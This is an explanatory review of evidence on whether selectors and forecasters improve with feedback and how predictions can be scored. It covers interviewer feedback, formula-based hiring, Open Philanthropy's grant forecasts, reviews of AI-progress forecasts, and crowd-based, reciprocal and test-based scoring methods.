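*Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,408 American venture capital funds with results up to 2020. A firm's past performance still predicted how its next fund would perform, though less strongly for funds raised after 2000. Investors must decide about the next fund before the previous one has finished, so they have to use interim results. Those results are only moderately correlated with the final ones, and firms tend not to ask for money when their interim results look bad.

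### Do selectors improve with feedback?

Feedback can change how interviewers rate people. In *Getting on the Same Page* (2016), Hartwell and Campion studied over 20,000 interviews by more than 100 interviewers at one employer, across more than four years. The interviewers received their own average rating, the averages of the other interviewers and the overall average. After this feedback, lenient interviewers gave lower ratings and severe ones gave higher ratings, and the lenient interviewers changed more. Interviewers also agreed with one another more after the first round of feedback, but later rounds had less consistent effects.

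Some of that movement could be regression to the mean, since an interviewer who happens to see strong applicants one year will probably see more ordinary ones the next. The more important limitation is that the interviewers learned how their ratings compared with their colleagues', but not how the people they rated went on to perform. If they were all too impressed by confident talkers, moving towards the group average would not correct that mistake.

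In a simulation in the same paper, interviewers' leniency and severity did not affect the validity of the ratings but did affect who got hired. An interviewer who gives everyone an extra point still ranks applicants in the same order. But if those applicants compete with people a stricter colleague interviewed, the extra point can get them the job. Comparing interviewers therefore makes the process fairer but does not improve anyone's judgment of people.

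Hartwell and Campion describe a "surprising dearth" of research on how feedback affects interviewers' ratings. No published study seems to have told selectors how the people they picked later performed, and then tested whether they chose better than selectors who were not told. Kahneman's officer selection comes closest, but it had no comparison group. There is therefore very little evidence either way on whether selectors improve with outcome feedback.

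Feedback would not necessarily help selectors. A review by Kluger and DeNisi, cited by Hartwell and Campion, found that feedback at work made later performance worse in about a third of cases. According to Brill and Wyner, NFL teams have changed their draft strategies little since Massey and Thaler published their criticism. The teams may have failed to learn, or they may never have accepted that value for money was the right goal.

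The benefit of the test seemed to grow in the months after firms introduced it, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that hiring managers and others needed time to learn how to use it. But the later estimates come from few locations, and the effect was smaller when the researchers followed a fixed set of locations.

These firms would be a good place to run the missing experiment. The average manager in the study made about 200 hires with the test available, and many workers left within months, so results arrive much sooner than for research grants. Hoffman and colleagues say the managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, and suggest that firms could give them more feedback on the quality of their hires. A firm could send reports on past hires to a random half of its managers, then compare how the two halves treated applicants with the same test ratings. If the managers who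 received reports made fewer exceptions, or better ones, the feedback would have improved their judgement.

### Letting a formula learn from the outcomes

An organisation can also use outcomes to improve a formula, whether or not its selectors learn anything. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 17 studies in which people and formulas predicted performance at work or in education. With one possible exception, the formulas used no information that the people lacked. For job performance, the formulas' validity was more than 50% higher than the experts' (above 0.45, for example, if the experts' was 0.30). Even experts who knew the job and the organisation lost accuracy when they combined the information in their heads.

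As in the lens model studies, experts probably lose accuracy by weighing the same information differently from one applicant to the next. Kuncel and colleagues report that the experts' extra insights usually add too little to make up for this loss. They also point out that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. An interviewer can therefore rate each answer separately, much as Kahneman's interviewers rated six traits, and use a formula to combine the ratings.

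*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that formulas predict better than expert intuition even when they give every rating the same weight. A new grant maker could use such a formula immediately, without having to estimate the weights from past results.

Equal weights can even beat weights fitted to a short record. Suppose a grant maker gives each applicant three ratings, uncorrelated with one another, whose correlations with later success are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35. A formula with the best possible weights would have a validity of 0.50, and one with equal weights would have a validity of 0.49. If the grant maker estimated the weights from 20 past grants, they would partly reflect luck, and a standard correction for overfitting gives an average validity of only about 0.44 on new applicants. By the same correction, the fitted formula would need roughly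 125 outcomes to catch up with equal weights.

The company that supplied the hiring test had far more outcomes than that. It matched applicants' answers with their later performance to find the questions that best predicted success in the job. A company that serves many employers can pool their results, whereas a manager sees only their own hires and probably forgets many of them. The formula based on those results also scores every applicant in the same way, while Kahneman and the other officer selectors set their statistics aside whenever a soldier made a strong impression.

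A formula can still repeat its makers' mistakes. If they measure success by how long people stay, it will favour people likely to stay, even if others would do better work. A firm also sees only how the people it hires perform, so to learn whether a test underrates red applicants, it has to hire some of them, preferably at random. Managers who overruled the test accidentally provided some of this evidence, but they chose which red applicants to hire, so those hires' results may not show how the others would have done.

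## Reviewing a track record

Selectors, and the people who build formulas for them, can learn only from outcomes that someone has collected. A review collects them and compares them with what people predicted. Before anyone knows the outcomes, someone must record each prediction with a probability, a date and a test that will settle it, and store it where nobody can quietly change it. Once the dates have passed, the reviewers score every prediction, compare the scores with a simple baseline, and look for patterns by topic and level of confidence. They should change how they judge only when a pattern is larger than luck would usually produce.

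### Writing predictions that someone can score

Nobody can score the prediction "Maria will probably do well", because both "probably" and "do well" are unclear. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, points out that "probably" could mean a 60% chance or a 90% chance. If Maria fails, the Brier score is 0.36 on the first reading and 0.81 on the second. A better prediction would give Maria a 70% chance of publishing a first-author paper in a peer-reviewed journal by the end of 2028.

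Vague wording can make a track record hard to judge. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to study old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, but found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because many were too imprecise to judge. A prediction without a deadline can be scored as right but never as wrong, because the event might still happen.

### Why memory can't replace a written record

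Before President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. After the trip, they asked the same people to recall their predictions. People who had thought the meeting unlikely recalled having thought it likely (Bernstein, 2016, *Looking Backward And Forward on Hindsight*). Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Someone who reviews predictions from memory will therefore find fewer mistakes than they made.

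Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, found a similar effect among people judging events they had never tried to predict. One event was a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. *Hindsight bias* describes how Fischhoff told each of four groups a different outcome, such as a British victory or a stalemate, and told a fifth group none. Being told an outcome made people think it had been more likely, even when it had not happened. They were mostly unaware of this effect, and overestimated what they and others would have known without being told.

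Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 people and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures from 2024 and 2025. Hindsight bias itself has broader support. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies by Guilbault and colleagues found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

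Warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to reduce it, so reviewers need the original numbers. A forecaster who changes their mind should add a new dated prediction and keep the old one.

### Easy questions and lenient scoring

A forecaster can improve their score by choosing easier questions. Suppose someone makes twenty hard predictions and averages 0.25. If they then give twenty near-certain events a 95% chance each, and all twenty happen, their average falls to about 0.13.

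In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) suspects that people do this on PredictionBook, a website where users choose what to predict. Scores there tend to be better for events further in the future. In the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers wrote the questions, forecasts were less accurate when the outcome was further away. The two groups of forecasters may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

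It helps to compare forecasts with a simple baseline, such as the base rate for the topic or a prediction that nothing will change, because these baselines also do well on easy questions. Even good forecasters can lose to them, as individual participants did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* by the Forecasting Research Institute.

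People who score their own predictions can also be too generous. Suppose someone gave each of 20 events an 80% chance, and 14 clearly happened, four clearly didn't and two are debatable. Counting both debatable events as hits brings the total to 16 of 20, which looks like perfect calibration, while counting both as misses leaves it at only 70%. The lawyers who overstated how often they had met their goals show how large such errors can be, though they may simply have forgotten the goals. Having a colleague do the scoring without seeing the probabilities is safer.

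### When a good decision turns out badly

Even with accurate scores, reviewers can draw the wrong lesson from a single result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their ratings averaged 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same facts in both cases.

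Across seven such pairs, successful decisions scored 0.70 higher on average. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the true effect may be larger. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, comparing ratings from different people instead of two ratings from the same person. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists this replication as a success.

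Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can sometimes be evidence about a decision. If a reviewer doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some sign that the decision was careless. Outcomes can also correct a wrong estimate of the odds. One death is almost no evidence of whether the 8% figure was right, but 30 deaths in 100 operations would show that it was far too low.

### An example that includes the rejected applicants

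Suppose a grant panel interviews 60 young researchers over three years and funds 20 of them. After each decision, the panel writes down the probability that the applicant will have a research job and a first-author paper four years later, taking into account whether they received a grant. When the four years are over, a colleague who has not seen the probabilities looks up all 60 people.

In earlier years, 60% of funded applicants and 35% of rejected ones passed this test. The baseline gives everyone the figure for their group.

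| Decision | Panel's stated chance | Applicants | Passed | Panel's Brier score | Baseline's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 80% | 12 | 7 (58%) | 0.290 | 0.243 |
| Funded | 60% | 8 | 5 (63%) | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Rejected | 40% | 15 | 6 (40%) | 0.240 | 0.243 |
| Rejected | 20% | 25 | 8 (32%) | 0.232 | 0.219 |
| Everyone | | 60 | 26 (43%) | 0.246 | 0.232 |

Of the people the panel funded, 60% passed, compared with 35% of the others. The panel may have chosen well, but the grants could also explain the gap. The baseline, which accounts for the grants but ignores what the panel learned in interviews, scored better than the panel. If the panel had followed up only the people it funded, it would not have known that a third of those it gave a 20% chance passed without a grant.

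The panel's 80% forecasts look overconfident, since only seven of the twelve people passed, but it shouldn't lower them yet. If each person really had an 80% chance, seven or fewer would pass about 7% of the time, and checking four groups makes it more likely that at least one will look this bad by chance. If the next three years brought the same result, the total would be 14 of 24. A total that low would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so lowering such forecasts would then be reasonable.

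Patterns by topic need the same check. Suppose six of the twelve people in the 80% group were historians and six were chemists, and four of the five who failed were historians. Even if historians and chemists were equally likely to fail, at least four of the five failures would come from the same field about a quarter of the time, so this result would be weak evidence that the panel should be stricter with historians.

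### Open Philanthropy's predictions about grants

Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the organisation's first experiments with numerical predictions to early 2016. Staff who recommended a grant could add predictions to their write-up, such as a 70% chance that the recipient would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. If the organisation approved the grant, the predictions went into a database, and the person who made them usually scored them later.

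By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring. They had scored 743 as true or false. Another 487 were overdue, mostly because the organisation waited to score them until a grant came up for renewal. Staff had marked the other 115 as "not assessed" because the wording was vague or checking would have taken too long.

| Stated chance | Predictions | Came true |
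|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Prieto calls this reasonably good calibration, except at the highest probabilities, where only five of eight events happened. If each event had a 95% chance, a result that poor would occur less than 1% of the time. But with only eight predictions, the true share could be from about 35% to 83%, so the size of the problem is unclear. Prieto suggests that staff lower predictions that feel almost certain, but warns that this may not suit everyone, because calibration varied a lot between people.

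The predictions were well calibrated but much weaker at separating events that happened from events that didn't. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, Prieto's slides for a 2022 workshop, breaks the Brier score of 0.217 into uncertainty (0.250) minus discrimination (0.037) plus calibration error (0.004). Always forecasting the base rate of about 50% would have scored 0.250. The predictions explained only about 15% of the variation in outcomes. Prieto reports Muehlhauser's hunch that discrimination requires research, while staff made most of their predictions in seconds or minutes. Staff may also have chosen questions that were hard to call, since a third of their forecasts were between 40% and 60%.

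The overdue predictions have not been scored, and if they turned out to be no better than the baseline, the overall score would rise somewhat, to 0.230. Some predictions, such as an 80% chance that the organisation would want to renew a grant, depended on the staff themselves. Prieto considered using outside scorers, but they would lack background knowledge, might see confidential information, and could annoy grant recipients by asking too many questions.

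Even perfect scores would not show that Open Philanthropy chose the right grants. The database covers only approved grants, so it cannot show how they compare with rejected ones. Correctly predicting that a charity will hire two people also does not measure how much good the charity does. Coefficient Giving says its grant makers still make such predictions, but it does not seem to have published newer scores.

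### Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed forecasts of AI progress, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all underestimated the pace of progress. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

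Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and later scored five formal forecasts made for it. Three outcomes fell within Todd's stated ranges, and the other two forecasts were much too low. One of the low forecasts was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. The score reached 94% by September. Todd also graded some looser predictions from a March 2025 article, rating about three as on track and three or four as too slow.

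The count of five leaves out what may have been Todd's worst forecast. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to a Millennium Prize problem, with a computer-checked proof. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86. A complete record would include it, although it was a single probability with no range and so didn't fit the way Todd counted the others.

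A review done before the deadline will also find more forecasts that were too low than too high. If someone predicts a score of 32% by December, a higher score in September proves the forecast too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. Todd's prediction that leading AI companies would have yearly revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, for example, was still open at the time of the review and might prove too high.

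Other reviewers reached different conclusions because they chose different forecasts or different tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the median forecasts of 421 volunteers. They predicted a score of 40% on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined $16 billion in yearly revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

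In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that they had helped to write. They estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to 75%. The median was 84% when they counted every prediction separately instead of averaging within categories first, but they thought that figure was less informative, even though it made their scenario look more accurate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He found it far too optimistic, because it implied that AI could reliably do tasks more than 100 times as long as those it managed inside the companies. Since different tests can give such different verdicts, forecasters should specify the test when they make the prediction,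 so that reviewers can't choose it after seeing the results.

Todd learned of two mistakes from the review. Todd had often assumed a pace halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and had treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small even though the score had doubled. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards. The corrections may have helped, but the later forecasts also had less time to go wrong. A useful comparison would have been someone who made forecasts on the same dates without reviewing earlier ones.

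### Has any organisation measured better judgement?

No organisation seems to have published a controlled test of whether regular reviews improve its staff's judgement. Prieto wrote of Open Philanthropy in a set of slides, "We don't seem to be getting more accurate over time". The reviews may still have helped, since later questions may have been harder and new staff may have replaced experienced ones.

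The record was also too short to show a modest improvement. The counts in the table imply that the scores of individual predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.19. If the 743 predictions were divided into an earlier and a later half, the difference between their average scores would have a margin of error of almost 0.03. The Good Judgment Project's training course improved scores by 0.01 to 0.025 on the same scale, so Open Philanthropy could have improved that much without noticing. Its staff made between three and eight predictions per grant, and the same luck may have affected all of a grant's results, which would make the margin wider.

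The oil company Shell is a more encouraging example. At sites where its geologists had forecast a 40% chance of finding oil, they found it less than 20% of the time. Instead of waiting for new cases, the company had them practise on old ones and then showed them what had happened. Afterwards, about three in ten of their 30% forecasts reportedly came true. The geologists made predictions about many similar sites and got clear answers. But there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the practice. Kahneman's army selectors were also regularly told how their predictions had turned out, but they went on judging soldiers as before.

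A large grant maker could test whether its reviews help by showing only a random half of its staff their scores for a few years. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.02 in the average score, the test would need about 1,400 scored predictions from each half, even if the outcomes were independent of one another. The total, about 2,800, is roughly the number of predictions Open Philanthropy's staff made in six years.

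## Judging predictions before their outcomes are known

Open Philanthropy's staff could score many of their predictions within a few years. A grant maker who wants to know whether a young researcher will do important work may have to wait ten years, and few people alive today will see the outcome of a forecast about 2100. Even after the wait, a forecast may be hard to score because, as Open Philanthropy notes about old long-range forecasts, a government may no longer reliably measure the predicted statistic.

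An organisation that can't wait for outcomes can trust people who have good short-term records. It can also replace the missing outcome with something available now, such as a crowd's opinion or a test score. Either way, it assumes that what it can measure today is related to accuracy years later.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Very few expert forecasts are old enough to test that assumption. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters gave the chance that each of about twenty countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast border changes and secessions. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them experts on the topic and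 the rest highly educated people from other fields.

The table gives Brier scores. The base rates are the true ones, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | Events that happened | Always stating the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
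| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts and non-experts both beat the base rate over 25 years, so long-range forecasting is not hopeless. On nuclear weapons, the experts did better than the non-experts. Their 25-year forecasts averaged 72% for countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% for the others, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. The experts didn't do better just by predicting nuclear weapons more often, because 23% of their forecasts above 50% were wrong, compared with 45% for non-experts.

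Expertise made no difference to forecasts of border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a nuclear bomb has clearer requirements than redrawing a border. They think one might be able to reproduce the experts' nuclear forecasts by asking a few questions, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme and whether it feared for its survival.

The experts' lead is less certain than the significance test implies, because the test treated 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases even though every declaration came from India, Pakistan or North Korea. Pakistan's 1998 tests account for five of the cases. The researchers also chose slow-changing topics to give forecasters a fair chance, so the scores don't show how well people can predict 25 years ahead in general.

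The nuclear experts led over both 5 and 25 years, but this is weak evidence that short-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy. The longer period includes the shorter one, so anyone who expected Pakistan to test a weapon soon got credit in both. A stronger check would compare each forecaster's accuracy up to 2002 with their accuracy about later events.

A single event can also reverse a long-range ranking. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the non-experts put it at 18%. No attack happened, so the experts got better scores. If one had happened in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the non-experts. For the century to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same chance, 40% and 42%, so even a reliable ranking would hardly help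 anyone choose between their estimates.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger study compared short-term accuracy with long-term forecasts directly. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered questions about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions were about events as far away as 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

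Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The groups tied overall but made large errors on particular topics. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

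| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, as did most of the forecasters in Todd's review. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

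The experts expected faster progress in both fields than the superforecasters did. This made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology, so their better AI forecasts may reflect general optimism about technology rather than greater knowledge.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that the more accurate people were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. Giving them more weight would therefore change the group's risk estimates little. The comparison could have missed a weak link, since a correlation among 169 people has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and luck on 38 questions would make any true link look weaker. It also doesn't show whether short-term accuracy is useful for long-term forecasting,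 because nobody knows yet whose estimates for 2100 are right.

### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Some mistakes in long-range forecasts are visible immediately. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A yearly risk of 1% therefore becomes 63% over a century. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should say 36% for ten years and 67% for 25.

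Most of the forecasters Tetlock and colleagues studied raised their long-term forecasts too little by this standard. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula on average, which the researchers take as a sign that logical forecasters are also accurate. But their statistical analysis found no significant link between expertise and how closely forecasts matched the formula.

Consistency is also a weak test. Risks can rise or fall over time, so a forecaster may depart from the formula deliberately. And forecasts can be perfectly consistent without being accurate, as when someone gives every event a 0% chance over every period.

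### Scoring forecasters against a crowd

When many people answer the same question, their combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of the individual ones. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed scoring forecasts against a crowd's forecast instead of the outcome.

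The method averages everyone's forecasts on a question to get *m*, then moves the average away from 50% with the formula *m*² ÷ (*m*² + (1 − *m*)²), which turns 70% into 84%. Each person's score is the squared distance between their forecast and this adjusted average, known as the proxy. Scores are available as soon as the forecasts are in.

Averages need this adjustment because people often have different pieces of evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and both are equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private, and both see heads. Each should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 68%. Someone who knew about both tosses would put it at 76%, so the average of 68% is too close to 50%. If they had both watched the same toss, 68% would be right and the adjustment would make the forecast worse.

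Scoring against a proxy can encourage honest forecasts as well as the Brier score does, but only if the proxy is right on average. If an event has probability *p* and the proxy differs from *p* by an average of *b*, someone who forecasts *y* has an expected score of

(*y* − *p* − *b*)² + the variance of the proxy

The variance is the same for everyone. The forecast that scores best is *p* + *b*, which equals *p* only when *b* is zero, so people get the best scores by sharing the crowd's error.

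Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project's 2013–14 tournament. They took 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they used proxy scores on up to 30 questions to pick the better forecaster, then checked whether that person had the better Brier score on 30 other questions.

With 30 questions, proxy scores and real outcomes picked the same person as the better forecaster 65% of the time. But 30 real outcomes can also pick the wrong person. To estimate how often, the researchers compared two separate sets of 30 resolved questions, which picked the same person 71% of the time. If each set is right with probability *c*, and the sets' mistakes are independent, they agree with probability *c*² + (1 − *c*)². Setting this equal to 0.71 gives *c* = 82%. By the same reasoning, proxy scores picked the truly better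 forecaster about 73% of the time.

Witkowski and colleagues describe this as about 89% of what real outcomes achieve. But a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so it may be fairer to compare the gains over guessing. Proxy scores gained 23 points and real outcomes gained 32, so proxy scores gained about 72% as much. With fewer than five questions, proxy scores did slightly better than real outcomes, presumably because one surprising event can decide such a short contest. As the number of questions grew, real outcomes did increasingly better than proxy scores.

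### Being right when the crowd is wrong

The Mathematical Olympiad question shows how scoring against a crowd can go wrong. If the superforecasters' 2.3% had served as the proxy, someone who forecast 2% would have scored better than someone who forecast 50%.

| Forecast | Score against the crowd in 2022 | Brier score after July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.25 |

An organisation using proxy scores would have preferred the first forecaster for almost three years. One surprise could still be luck. But if a crowd underestimates AI progress on every question, a forecaster who sees this will get a worse proxy score every time, and adding more questions about AI will strengthen the false impression that they forecast badly.

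This matters especially to grant makers, who may be looking for people whose promise others have missed. If a foundation judged its interviewers by how closely they agreed with the panel, an interviewer good at finding such people would look worse than one who copied the average.

### Similarity to peers

Researchers can also compare forecasters with one another without first combining their forecasts. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* describes comparison with peers as one way to avoid the long wait for outcomes. It cites *The wisdom of many in few*, in which Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) looked for individuals as wise as the crowd.

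A simple measure of similarity is the average squared distance between one person's forecast and each of the others. Suppose three peers say 10%, 20% and 30%, and a fourth person says 50%. The squared distances are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.097. This equals the squared distance from the peers' average, 0.09, plus the variance of their forecasts, 0.007. The variance doesn't depend on the fourth person's forecast, so this measure rewards closeness to the peers' simple average, and it has the same weakness as that average when the peers share an error.

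Telling the Future, written by a forecaster, reports that scores based on other people's forecasts can be almost as good at judging forecasters as scores based on outcomes. That can be true only while people forecast independently. If they can see the crowd's forecast and know how the organisers will score them, they can copy the crowd and look skilled without knowing anything about the question.

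### Predicting what other forecasters will say

In reciprocal scoring, people predict other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions whose outcomes come very late or never, such as how many lives a policy would save. The organisers recruit people with good records and divide them into separate groups. Each person tries to match the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

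But people who are rewarded for agreeing can settle on a lazy answer. Suppose three people must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If they win only when all three agree, then once they have agreed on any of these answers, nobody can gain by switching alone. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer is stable if everyone knows that at least one person always works hard, and expects that anyone who works hard will reach the same figure.

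Expecting careful people to agree is a strong assumption. Someone who has read an important report in a language nobody else speaks does better by ignoring it, because the other group's forecast won't reflect it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But large teams don't help if most people find the report and wrongly dismiss it. Friends in different groups could also agree on their answers in advance.

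In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method by asking 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for June 30, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers promised one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, prizes went to people at random. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

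| Group | People | Error of the main forecast | Error across five points of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Reciprocal scoring improved the main forecasts about as much as ordinary scoring did. It did slightly but significantly worse on the wider measure, which covered how high or low people thought each figure might go. The experiment shows that the method can motivate people to make better forecasts, but not that people with good reciprocal scores are better forecasters. An organisation would need to know whether they are before using the scores to choose between people.

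Another study from the summer of 2020 shows why agreement isn't enough. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters separately estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 various policies would prevent. Their rankings of 13 policies correlated at 0.83. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective single policy.

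The participants also forecast how many people would die without any new policy. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

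### A one-hour test of forecasting ability

Forecasters can be judged with a test, without a crowd. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a one-hour test explained 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, meaning the variation between people in how accurate they were on a range of questions. This doesn't mean that 75% of their forecasts were right, or that the test can show whether a particular forecast will come true.

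The test combines reasoning problems with real forecasting questions, so part of it is a short track record. The organisers can score the problems immediately but must wait a month or more for the answers to the forecasting questions. Telling the Future reports that the whole test explains over 60% of the variance, while the problems alone explain about 40%.

The paper's abstract does not explain how the researchers calculated the 75%. It may come from a different version of the test, or it may leave out variance due to luck. For example, if luck caused 20% of the variance in people's accuracy, a test that explained 60% of the total variance would explain 75% of the variance not due to luck.

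Some of the problems test denominator neglect, the tendency to think that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10 because 9 is larger than 1. Others test how well people revise a probability after new evidence. These specialised skills predicted accuracy even after the researchers allowed for general intelligence.

The test identifies weak forecasters better than it identifies the very best. About two-thirds of the superforecasters who took it scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who hired only from the top quarter would miss the other third.

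### Choosing the most useful problems

*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* uses data from the same project to shorten the testing. Researchers first give a large group all the tests, and estimate how easy each test is and how sharply its scores rise with ability. A new person then starts with the test that reveals most about someone of average ability. A computer uses the result to estimate their ability, chooses the test that would reveal most about someone at that level, and repeats the process. It can also account for how long each test takes.

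In a pilot study with 170 people, average scores on the full set of tests, which took 103 minutes, had a correlation of 0.70 with forecasting accuracy. Six of the most informative tests took 17 minutes and had a correlation of 0.61. Adding two more raised the correlation to 0.67 and the time to 38 minutes. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 forecasting questions, the full set had a correlation of about 0.67, which means the scores accounted for about 45% of the variance in accuracy.

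The researchers then worked out which tests the computer would have chosen for 146 people from the pilot. It would have given most of them the tests in nearly the same order, so a fixed list of short tests would probably work almost as well. Choosing tests by how much they revealed per minute was more useful. Testing beyond an hour added little.

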